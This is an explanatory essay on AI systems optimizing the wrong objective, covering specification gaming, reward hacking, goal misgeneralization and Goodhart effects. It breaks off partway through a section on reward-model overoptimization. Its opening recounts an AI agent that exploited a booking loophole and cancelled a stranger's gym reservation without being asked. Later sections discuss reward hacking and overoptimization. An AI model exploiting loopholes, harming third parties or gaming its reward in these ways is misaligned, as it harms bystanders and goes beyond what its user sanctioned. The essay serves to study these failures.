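# Semantic misalignment: AI outputs precisely optimized for the wrong objective

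## What it means to optimize precisely for the wrong objective

Semantic misalignment is a failure in which an AI system achieves the objective people gave it, but that objective does not capture what they wanted. A system told to increase a news site's clicks can do so with headlines that readers learn to distrust, and one told to increase a shop's revenue can do so by selling to customers who never come back. Both systems work, perhaps extremely well, but their objectives do not match the purposes behind them. Making such a system better at its task therefore does not fix the problem and can make it worse. Most researchers study this failure under other names, such as specification gaming and reward hacking, and the basic worry is much older than the current generation of AI.

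### The gym waitlist

A small case from Australia shows most of the elements of optimizing for the wrong objective. Andrew Bird, of Melbourne, wanted a place in a Pilates class that often fills up, so he asked an AI agent, a program that acts on its own to reach a given goal, to book it. According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, the agent found that the gym's booking software did not enforce the restrictions it showed to human visitors, and it booked classes further ahead than the gym's rules permit. When Bird asked it to move him up a waitlist, it cancelled someone else's reservation without being told to.

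The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes the agent's messages, which show how this happened. Bird was fourth on the waitlist. The software let any user cancel another user's booking because it never checked whose booking it was. The agent tried this on the person in first place, and it worked, moving Bird up to third. He told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't, because the software did check identity when creating a reservation or joining a waitlist. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back, and nobody appears to have told them.

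The accounts differ on the order of events. CSIRO and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) place Bird's request before the cancellation. In The Next Web's version, the agent had removed the stranger, as a test of what it could do, before Bird asked about the queue. Security researcher Florian Roth objected that Bird more or less invited the result by asking for first place when no legitimate feature could deliver it. A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, relaying the BBC, adds that the episode dates from April 2026, four months before the broadcaster ABC reported it, and that Bird has since deleted his blog post about it without explaining why.

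So the case rests largely on one man's account and doesn't show how often agents behave this way, but it is still a good illustration. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, used it as an example. It described the removal as achieving the requested task "in an unintended way" and warned that agents may find loopholes that technically meet an objective but conflict with what the user intended (ASD, 2026).

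### The parts of the failure

The *intended objective* is what the people concerned want from the system, including what they left unsaid. Bird wanted to attend the class on the same terms as any other member. He never said that nobody else should lose a place over it, but he tried to reverse the cancellation, which suggests he would have said so if the question had come up.

The *stated objective* is the instruction, metric or reward that the system actually receives. Here it was a request to move up the list.

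A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the intended objective. Here, the proxy was Bird's position in the queue. Position usually tracks what a member wants, because members usually move up when people ahead of them get in or drop out. But deleting a stranger who is ahead in the queue improves the number just as much. The stranger's place is an *omitted attribute*, something people care about that the stated objective leaves out.

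Using a proxy can be reasonable. The philosophical paper *against proxy* points out that proxies let people make decisions when their true values are too complicated to measure, and it examines when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes. That depends largely on *optimization pressure*, which is how hard a system searches for outputs that score well on the stated objective. A person might have refreshed the booking page a few times and given up, but the agent tried the commands behind the page until one changed the number. Under light pressure, the difference between moving up the list and getting into the class fairly would have stayed harmless, because hardly anyone would have found the faulty command.

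The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification by comparing two functions of a situation $x$ and the system's output $y$. The true objective $r^*(x,y)$ measures how good the output really is, which nobody observes directly. Training instead uses a proxy reward $\tilde{r}(x,y)$, which developers build from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. Misspecification occurs whenever $\tilde{r}$ ranks outputs differently from $r^*$.

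The survey is about training rewards, but the same test works for an instruction. Let $y_1$ be "stay fourth and wait" and $y_2$ be "cancel the stranger". Then

$$\tilde{r}(x,y_2) > \tilde{r}(x,y_1) \quad\text{while}\quad r^*(x,y_2) < r^*(x,y_1).$$

One reversed pair like this is enough for misspecification, but reward hacking also requires optimization to shift the system systematically towards outputs that raise $\tilde{r}$ and lower $r^*$. A metric can therefore contain reversed pairs for years without causing problems, until someone uses it as the objective for a system that is good at finding them.

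### Errors, incompetence and wrongly learned goals

A system can let its users down in other ways, and the differences matter because the repairs differ.

An output can be semantically misaligned even if every sentence in it is true, so semantic misalignment differs from plain factual error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that a system presents as fact. The agent's messages to Bird contain no obvious example. Its diagnosis of the booking software was specific, down to which commands checked the user's identity and which one did not.

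Error and a wrong objective can still occur together. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no more accurate. An observer who saw only the systems' wrong answers would classify them as errors, but the objective was part of the cause, since the feedback rewarded whatever persuaded the evaluators.

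Incompetence is easier to detect than semantic misalignment. An incompetent system fails at the stated objective, for example by booking the wrong class or never finding the booking page, and anyone who checks its score can see the failure. A semantically misaligned system scores well, so people who check only the score think it succeeded.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead classify harms by what the AI system knows. They reserve "misalignment" for cases where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. If the system did not know that its outputs would cause harm the developer did not intend, they call it a mistake. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance.

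Semantic misalignment can fall on either side of the boundary between misalignment and mistakes. An agent that can tell its user would object, and goes ahead anyway, is misaligned in DeepMind's sense. A ranking system that counts clicks and has no information about trust looks more like a mistake, but it fits that definition poorly, because the definition covers short sequences of outputs that directly cause harm and readers lose trust slowly. DeepMind also uses "knowing" broadly enough to include "instinctive" biases from training, so more cases count as misalignment than would under the word's everyday meaning.

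Definitions of misalignment differ on whose intent counts. DeepMind's definition refers to the developer. Bengio and colleagues allow misalignment to be relative to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The gym case requires this wider definition, because the agent went against a user's wishes and the person who lost a place was neither user nor developer.

Goal misgeneralization is the related concept that is hardest to separate from semantic misalignment. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from goal misspecification, in which the specified objective is an imperfect proxy for the goal the developer intended. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but wrongly applies it in new situations. In the standard example, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place during training.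 When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The reward was specified correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. But the agent learned to go to the end of the level, which had the same result in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define this as a failure that can happen even when the specification is correct, in which the learned program competently pursues an undesired goal.

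*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives a more everyday example. Before COVID-19, a user scheduled meetings only at restaurants. The user's chatbot was still a capable scheduler, but it learned to schedule meetings at restaurants when it should have learned to schedule them wherever the user preferred.

The two problems need different fixes. Rewriting the coin game's reward would not help, because the reward was already right, but moving the coin around during training plausibly would. When a system is trained on a click metric, changing the metric could help, but varying the training would not, because the metric would still count clicks.

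*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a system can have both faults at once. The forum essay *Here's two different ways an AI can turn out unfriendly* draws a further distinction, using the example of an AI that seems, in training, to be trying to make people happy. The AI may be pursuing a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but diverges in extreme ones, or it may never have pursued happiness at all, only a mixture of goals that happened to correlate with the training objective.

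Unlike in the coin game, agents built on language models have a further complication, which is that the user's request is only part of what steers them. Bird's agent was also shaped by the developer's training of the underlying model, which presumably aimed, among other things, to produce a model that fills in what users leave unsaid. One can blame the request for omitting the stranger, or the training for producing a model that needed to be told about the stranger. Both explanations fit the published facts, and a handful of WhatsApp messages is too little evidence to decide between them.

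### The name

"Semantic misalignment" is an informal label with no settled definition in the sense used here. The glossary in Bengio and colleagues' report has no entry for it.

"Semantic misalignment" has a more common technical use in research on systems that handle several kinds of data at once, where it means a mismatch in meaning between representations, typically of a text and an image. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) calls this "cross-modal misalignment", in which a caption may omit some meaningful features of the picture it describes and distort others.

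*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) studies the opposite condition, in which separate vision and language models represent a picture and its caption in corresponding ways. It measures how well that correspondence holds up when photographs are altered. Turning a photograph grey or rotating it by 15 degrees changes its look but keeps its meaning. Removing the foreground objects or their surroundings takes away part of the meaning, and this weakened the correspondence substantially. None of these experiments involves a system that pursues the wrong objective. A search for "semantic misalignment" will probably return mostly work on pictures and captions.

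Evidence on this failure appears under other labels. The most common is *specification gaming*. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes the standard definition, which Krakovna and colleagues gave in 2020, as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The word "gaming" suits an agent that hunts for loopholes better than a recommender that counts clicks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses "goal misalignment" for agents that follow the letter of a request but violate its spirit. Perhaps the closest label is "optimized misalignment", which Anca Dragan uses in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*.

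### Older statements of the idea

CSIRO uses the example of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and lost everything else he valued. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made the classic statement about machines in 1960. If a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in once it has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Bird's difficulty was irrevocability, since he noticed the problem at once but could not put the stranger back.

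The management scholar Steven Kerr described the same pattern among people in his 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In one of his examples, universities hope that professors will teach well but reward them for research and publications. The professors know what the university hopes for but respond to the reward anyway, an early hint that a system could understand the intention behind its instructions and still not act on it.

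In the same year, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, where officials hoped to steer the economy using statistical relationships they had observed in it. He warned, in what is now known as Goodhart's law, that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on Keith Hoskin when writing about British universities in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

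Strathern's sentence is more memorable than Goodhart's but less careful, because it makes the failure sound automatic and immediate. Goodhart wrote "tend" and attributed the failure to pressure, a relationship that later researchers have described mathematically. His version fits AI training better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that high proxy reward does accompany genuine quality early in training, and that the two diverge only as optimization continues.

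## How the question asked comes to differ from the question meant

A purpose usually passes through several people before it becomes something a machine can optimize. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process in operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like delivery routes and work shifts. A stakeholder explains the task and the business rules in ordinary language. Domain specialists interpret the explanation, operations researchers turn it into formulas, and modelers write the code. Each group can misread what it receives from the one before. A language model that writes the code directly from the explanation avoids these hand-offs, but it also leaves out the people who might have asked what the stakeholder meant.

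### Five ways to lose the meaning

Suppose the owner of an online furniture shop tells an AI system to "increase customer value". The system controls the shop's prices, recommendations and emails. She means that customers should get more use and pleasure from what they buy, at prices that keep the shop in business. The system could end up with a different objective in at least five ways.

An ambiguous phrase can make the question asked differ from the question meant. "Customer value" can mean what a shop is worth to its customers or what the customers are worth to the shop. Suppose a customer would pay up to $w$ for a chair that costs the shop $c$ and sells at price $p$. The customer gains $w-p$ and the shop gains $p-c$. On the second reading, the objective becomes *maximize profit per customer*, and the simplest way to do that is to raise $p$. As long as the customer still buys, each dollar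 added to the price moves a dollar of gain from the customer to the shop.

Even if the system reads the phrase correctly, it can't observe anyone's pleasure in a chair, so it needs a proxy. Suppose it uses spending, on the theory that people spend more where they are happier. The objective is now *maximize the average order*, a substituted target. Spending and satisfaction may well have been correlated in the shop's past records, but a $200 minimum order would raise the average by turning away customers who only wanted a lamp.

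A better measure can still leave something out. *Maximize customers' ratings of their purchases* is closer to what the owner had in mind, but it omits her costs, so the system can send everybody a free upgrade. Li and colleagues describe the same mechanism in workforce planning. If a staffing plan counts wages and hiring costs but not the cost of firing people, layoffs appear free, and the optimizer may repeatedly fire and rehire workers to match demand.

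The owner also has requirements. She won't sell a cot that is under a safety recall, however much someone wants it. An objective can turn this requirement into a preference by putting a price on violations:

$$\text{maximize } R - \lambda n,$$

where $R$ is the total of all ratings, $n$ is the number of recalled items sold and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. If selling a recalled cot adds 8 points to $R$ and $\lambda$ is 5, the sale improves the score by 3. A larger penalty would stop this sale, but the owner's rule never had a price in it.

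The reverse mistake is to state a preference as a requirement. Suppose a seller would like customers in different places to wait about equally long for delivery, other things being equal. If she tells an AI to *maximize ratings, subject to identical delivery times*, it will make everyone wait as long as the customer on the most remote island.

The objective also has to cover a limited period. *Maximize ratings given within a week of delivery* favors a chair that looks good when it arrives but wobbles a few months later. The shop is measuring roughly the right thing over too short a period, a common problem in commerce.

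These losses overlap, and several can occur at once. Average order size, for instance, could be a misreading of "value" or a poor substitute for it. Distinguishing the losses is still useful because they need different fixes. A clarifying question would settle the ambiguous word in seconds, but it might not help with an omitted attribute that the owner hasn't thought of either.

### Errors of the third kind

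By 1957, statistics textbooks listed two kinds of error, finding an effect that isn't there and missing one that is. That year, in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, A. W. Kimball added a third, giving the right answer to the wrong problem. He had in mind consultants who answer a client's question competently without understanding what the client needs to know. Ian Mitroff and Tom Featheringham took the idea beyond statistics in *On Systemic Problem Solving and the Error of the Third Kind* (1974). They defined the error as the probability of having solved the wrong problem when one should have solved the right one.

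More data usually reduces the first two kinds of error, because they are mistakes about a given question, but it does not reduce the third. With a million orders instead of a thousand, the furniture shop could estimate its average order size very precisely and still have no sign that raising it was the wrong goal. The definition also assumes that somebody can say which problem was the right one, which is easier for a consultant who can ask the client than for an organization whose members want different things.

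### Cost in place of illness

One of the best-documented cases in machine learning comes from American health care. Health systems buy prediction software to find patients with complex health needs and place them in programs that offer extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm of this type that affects millions of patients and gives each one a risk score. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the study's data set had 100,009 observations. At the hospital studied, the slides add, patients above the 97th percentile entered the program automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration.

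The researchers compared the scores with the patients' health. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally sick. But among patients the algorithm rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

The bias arose because the algorithm predicted health-care costs instead of sickness, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had worse access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Slides in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias* report that the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, "exactly as we designed it to do". An audit comparing predicted and actual costs would therefore have found nothing wrong.

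Black patients made up 17.7% of those whom the algorithm selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would be 46.5% without the disparity. The abstract can be misread as giving the proportion of Black patients who receive help, but the SCAN slides show that both figures describe the racial make-up of the fast-tracked group. The 46.5% figure is an estimate of what would happen if equal scores meant equal health, rather than a count of patients in a corrected program.

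The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted health. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this cut the bias by 86% on one measure, while HealthExec gives 84%. HealthExec adds that the researchers were setting up a continuing, unpaid collaboration to improve the algorithm further. Eight of the top US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American.

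Changing the target removed most of the bias, which is good evidence that the target was at fault. The result does not show that hospitals went on to use the revised version.

### From a verbal task to the wrong program

People chose the target of the health-care algorithm. Language models now make similar choices when they turn a verbal task into a mathematical program, which consists of decision variables, constraints and an objective that solver software then optimizes. Li and colleagues compiled a taxonomy of 83 specific mistakes that can occur in this step. They call four of them "objective semantic mapping errors":

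- The program maximizes what it should minimize, or the reverse.
- It optimizes a related but different quantity.
- It turns a hard requirement into a penalty that the solver can choose to pay.
- It turns a preference into a hard requirement.

Omitted terms, such as the cost of firing workers, fall into a neighboring category.

Their example of a substituted objective concerns refrigerated deliveries. The company wants its longest route to be as short as possible, so that no load spends too long on the road. If $L_k$ is the length of vehicle $k$'s route, the right objective is

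$$\min \max_k L_k, \quad\text{but the program contains}\quad \min \sum_k L_k.$$

The second version minimizes total distance instead of the longest route. Suppose one plan gives three vehicles routes of 100 km each, and another gives them 50, 50 and 170 km. The first plan is better under the right objective because its longest route is only 100 km, but the wrong objective selects the second because its total is 270 km instead of 300. The solver reports an optimal solution in either case, and both objectives are about distance, so a quick reader might not notice the difference.

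To see how often models make such mistakes, Li and colleagues tested 13 language models on 484 problems with expert-checked solutions, and operations-research experts examined all 6,292 outputs. Errors in the objective appeared in 92 outputs, or about 1.5%, compared with 18% for errors in the decision variables, 11% for the code and 9% for the constraints. The experts labeled errors only by these broad categories, so the study gives no separate rate for the four mapping errors, but their combined rate can't exceed 1.5%.

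Errors in the constraints can also change a task's meaning, so we can't conclude that the models nearly always preserved it. If every flight needs exactly one captain but the program requires at least one, the solver may assign two captains to the same flight. Some of the variable errors are closer to technical slips, such as allowing 0.7 of a truck, but others change what problem the program describes.

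The usual way to grade these systems is to check whether the program's optimal value matches the reference answer, which misses many errors. Li and colleagues' counts add up to 4,788 outputs that passed this check, and the experts found 580 of them, about 12%, to be structurally wrong. The rate ranged from 1.0% for one general-purpose model to 31.1% for a small model fine-tuned for this kind of work. A wrong program can produce the right number when its mistake doesn't affect the case being tested. For example, a program that omits a company's limit of ten trucks can still give the right answer for a day that needs only six.

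Li and colleagues also built a checker, OptArgus, in which several specialized AI agents inspect the finished program. On objective errors it scored 0.54 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real errors a checker finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, while a single-agent version scored 0.40. So even a tool designed to find these errors does so rather unreliably.

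These numbers shouldn't be applied to the strongest current systems. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because those models would have made too few errors to study, although the researchers expect such models to fail on harder problems. Every model tested also had the advantage of a written goal and rules for each problem, whereas someone who asks for more "customer value" supplies far less.

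### Missed intent in chatbots

*The Intent Gap*, from tianpan.co, misinterprets a figure from *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) when it claims that missed intent accounts for 32% of all unsatisfactory responses. It describes missed intent as cases where a model answers a question correctly but misses what the user needed.

Kim and colleagues paid people to submit recent ChatGPT conversations containing responses that had dissatisfied them. After filtering, they had 377 such GPT-3.5 responses from 94 users. Participants labeled each response with one or more of seven complaints. "Intent understanding" accounted for 168 of the 522 complaints, which gives the 32% figure. Assuming no response received the same label twice, this complaint applied to about 45% of responses.

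The category also covers much more than correct answers to the wrong question. It includes any response that fails to reflect the user's "intent, instruction, or context", so a chatbot that ignores an instruction belongs there too. Because participants submitted only responses that had annoyed them, the study can't show how often ChatGPT missed the intent overall. It would also leave out cases where users never realized they had received the wrong thing, which matter most for semantic misalignment.

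The blog post misreports a second figure. In the study, 67% is the success rate of one tactic, stating the request more specifically, across all kinds of complaint. The post presents it as the share of intent failures that users eventually resolved by correcting the chatbot. Users resolved only 28% of their complaints overall, partly because in about a third of cases they didn't try. Participants also rated inaccurate information as more severe than missed intent, at 6.5 out of 10 on average compared with 5.6.

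*WildFeedback* (2024) also gives contrary evidence on frequency. It classifies signs of dissatisfaction in users' messages during conversations and finds that the complaints often stem from factual errors. The difference in method may explain part of the disagreement, since people can object to a wrong date immediately but may need to look back to see that an answer didn't serve their purpose. Either way, the 32% figure should not be used as a measure of semantic misalignment. Kim and colleagues do show that users of a 2023 chatbot often felt misunderstood, and that spelling out what they wanted was the most effective response.

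Sometimes a user settles on the wrong question before typing anything. Programmers call this the XY problem, in which a person with problem X decides that Y would solve it and asks only about Y. tianpan.co describes someone who asked two models for a command that prints the last three characters of a filename. Both supplied it without asking whether the person wanted the file extension. The last three characters of "photo.jpg" are its extension, but for "report.docx" the command prints "ocx".

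### Reconstructing the intention afterwards

The filename example works because it seems obvious what the person wanted, although nobody in the story says so. It is easy to feel sure of someone's intention after seeing a result that looks wrong. Großmann (2026) generalizes this worry in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He argues that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. After something goes wrong, a critic can nearly always find one of these that the outcome violated. Almost any harm then counts as "unintended", and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation that nobody can test.

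The objection somewhat weakens the gym case. Andrew Bird tried to undo the cancellation only after learning what the agent had done. Perhaps he would have objected beforehand, or perhaps he minded only once an actual stranger was involved.

Großmann proposes judging a system against intentions, or other targets, that people have fixed in advance. He compares this to negligence law, which asks what someone could have known at the time and doesn't infer carelessness from a bad result. Fixing the target in advance is worthwhile because hindsight distorts such judgments. In a 1995 study he cites, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should take precautions against a flood, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify them. Other participants learned that the flood had happened, and a majority of them found the city negligent for not having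 taken the same precautions.

Of the studies on translation loss, Li and colleagues' best meets this rule, because its problem descriptions and expert solutions existed before any model produced an answer. Kim and colleagues' study meets it least well, because participants read a response they disliked and then reported, up to 30 days later, what they had wanted.

The health-care study passes, with a reservation. The purpose of these programs was to help patients with complex needs, and that was settled before anyone examined the algorithm. The number of chronic illnesses measures need without depending on the algorithm's output. But an insurer that bought the software to hold down spending could reply that cost was the right target. If so, the algorithm did what this buyer intended, and the objection, which could be more serious, is to the buyer's aims rather than to how they were translated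 into a target.

Taken literally, though, the rule excludes too much. People leave attributes out of an objective largely because they didn't think to mention them. If only recorded intentions count, the furniture shop's owner can't complain when the system gives away her stock, because she never said she wanted to stay in business. Trying to write everything down doesn't solve the problem either, since the longer list is still a stated objective and will have omissions of its own.

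A weaker version of the rule avoids this by requiring only that the standard exist before the outcome, not that it appear in the request. The gym had its own limits on how far ahead members could book, and members presumably took for granted that they couldn't cancel one another's places. It also helps to ask people who don't know the outcome. If they see the plan to send every customer a free upgrade and say it isn't what the owner asked for, hindsight can't be the reason.

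Großmann thinks fixing a target in advance is difficult for three reasons. People disagree about what the target should be. It is hard to find out what they want and what an action will lead to. And the target changes, partly because AI systems can alter the preferences people later use to judge them. He illustrates the second difficulty with an AI system that helps a drug company optimize how a protein binds. The work looks harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction.

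All three difficulties are much worse for "human values" than for a delivery route, and Großmann accepts that systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. A charge of semantic misalignment is therefore most convincing when the purpose is narrow and evidence of it predates the result. The time horizon should also have been clear beforehand. In another of his examples, an AI system invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system was aligned with what people wanted and knew then, and if Transformers caused severe harm decades later, that alone wouldn't make it misaligned. The owner of the furniture shop has a stronger case when her chairs wobble by spring, because everybody knew at the time of the sale that a chair should last longer than that.

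## Why stronger optimization can widen the gap

In the gym case, an intensive search exposed a flaw that light use would not have revealed. Optimizing a proxy can also help people at first and then harm them as the optimization gets stronger.

### Ten units of effort

A headline writer divides 10 units of effort between making a headline attractive ($a$) and making it accurate ($c$), so $a+c=10$. The headline gets $a$ clicks. Its value to readers is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{c}$, because they benefit both from noticing an article and from knowing what it contains, and each extra unit of attractiveness or accuracy helps less than the one before.

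| Attraction $a$ | Accuracy $c$ | Clicks | Reader's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Clicks rise throughout, but value rises only until the writer splits the effort equally, and then it falls. The click count doesn't show when this happens. Going from $a=4$ to $a=5$ and from $a=5$ to $a=6$ each adds one click, but the first change helps the reader and the second hurts. By $a=10$ the value is down to 3.16, the same as the reader would get from a fully accurate headline with no attraction.

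Past data wouldn't reveal the problem either. If every headline so far had between 1 and 4 units of attraction, the ones with more clicks would always have given more value, and an analyst could reasonably recommend clicks as the target. But that recommendation would be wrong for a system that writes kinds of headlines the staff has never tried.

The effect of optimization also depends on the starting point. A dull but careful newspaper at $a=2$ gains from a moderate push for clicks, while even a slight push does harm at a tabloid already at $a=7$. The formula is invented, so finding out where real publications stand takes field experiments with readers.

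### When the objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person's utility $U$ increases with each of $L$ attributes of the world. A resource constraint limits which combinations of attributes are feasible. Raising any attribute uses up more of the resources, so raising one eventually requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a fixed proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The machine then moves through feasible states until the proxy score is as close as possible to its maximum.

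If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If accuracy were still above its floor, the machine could give up a little of it, put the freed effort into attraction and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final. This happens even if the objective doesn't penalize accuracy, because any remaining accuracy takes effort that could be used to raise the score.

The headline example ends this way, at $c=0$, but the reader's loss is limited. The main theorem concerns unlimited losses. Pick any level of utility $u$, however low. Optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push utility down to $u$ or below if two conditions hold:

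- For every $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, no attribute can go off to infinity in either direction while the person stays satisfied.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. How low depends on $u$.

The proof starts with the set of all feasible states that the person would rate at $u$ or better. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the machine can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the resources this frees to raise the proxy score above that of any state in the set. A machine that keeps pursuing the maximum must therefore eventually pass the set's best score and stay above it. Every state it visits after that lies outside the set, so the person rates it below $u$.

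Removing the floor on accuracy in the headline example makes the possible loss unlimited. Suppose headlines can be misleading, so that accuracy can go below zero, and each unit below zero lowers the reader's value by one unit. Making things up saves effort, which the writer can put into attraction. At $a=19$ and $c=-9$, the reader's value is $\sqrt{19}-9$, or about $-4.6$. At $a=110$ and $c=-100$, it is about $-90$, and clicks are still rising.

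The theorem depends on the first condition. If the reader's value were $a+c$, every split of the effort would be worth 10, and a system could maximize clicks without hurting anyone. The theorem applies when trade-offs that start out worthwhile become worse and worse, for instance because the tenth unit of attraction benefits the reader less than the first.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a site that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the site optimizes only revenue and engagement quality. Utility first rises from 16 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero. In their simulation,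 optimizing a proxy made of any two attributes eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

These strong assumptions often fail in practice. The constraint makes every attribute compete with every other, but many attributes left out of the proxy help increase it. A furniture shop that maximizes sales can't let its chairs collapse on delivery, because refunds and bad reviews would reduce sales. But this doesn't protect customers from chairs that start to wobble only after the shop has stopped measuring their effect on sales.

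Floors are also common, since a disappointed reader can cancel a subscription and a court can stop a seller who goes too far. Real systems rarely reach the maximum either, because they get stuck or run out of computing time, and companies revise their metrics. So I wouldn't read the theorem as a forecast that most incomplete objectives end in disaster. When one of its conditions fails, the theorem no longer guarantees unlimited loss, but a loss can still occur. In the original headline example, accuracy has a floor, and the reader still loses 29% of the value available at the peak.

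### Choosing by a noisy score

A proxy can also mislead without leaving anything out. Suppose an editor scores many drafts and publishes the one with the highest score $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the draft's real quality and $X$ is an error in the scoring. The errors average zero, so the scores aren't biased for or against any draft. But picking the highest score favors drafts with positive errors, so the winner's score usually overstates its quality.

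If $V$ and $X$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), then

$$E[V \mid U=u]=\frac{u}{2}.$$

A draft that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a more general formula, in which quality accounts for a share $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X))$ of an unusual score. This share shrinks as scoring gets noisier.

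Selecting from more drafts still helps in this case. The best of 10 drafts has an average score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. The best of 10,000 has an average score of 5.45 and an average quality of 2.72. The gap between score and quality more than doubles, so an editor who trusts the scores will be more disappointed, despite getting a better draft.

The result changes if errors are occasionally enormous. Suppose one draft in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring software that adds a huge bonus, and these bonuses vary so much that the draft with the largest one always wins. The winning draft's quality is then no better than average, which is 0.

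| Drafts to choose from | Quality of winner, normal errors | Quality of winner, with rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The fault almost never matters when the editor chooses from 10 drafts, but with 10,000 the editor is nearly certain to find it. Choosing from more drafts improves the result at first and then wipes out the entire gain, even though no draft was made worse to raise its score.

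Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result of this kind for heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, as with financial returns. When two such quantities have a large sum, the most likely explanation is that one is extreme, rather than that both are fairly large. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of whatever passes falls back to the average as the required score rises. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, expected quality grows without limit as the required score rises, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

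Whether errors are independent of quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote. Quality is normally distributed, and scores are exact except for drafts within one standard deviation of average, whose scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but nearly every extremely high score belongs to a mediocre draft with a lucky error, because extraordinary drafts are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected quality as 0. By my calculation it should be 1, since drafts at the upper edge of the noisy range need the least luck. Either way, quality eventually stops improving as the editor selects harder.

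### The overoptimization experiments of 2022

AI developers face the editor's problem when they train chatbots. They collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and optimize a language model for the reward model's score. By 2022, researchers had often noticed that pushing the score too far made the answers worse, but measuring the effect carefully would have required many human judgments.

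Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided the expense by replacing the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model, so they always knew the "true" quality that a developer would have to guess.

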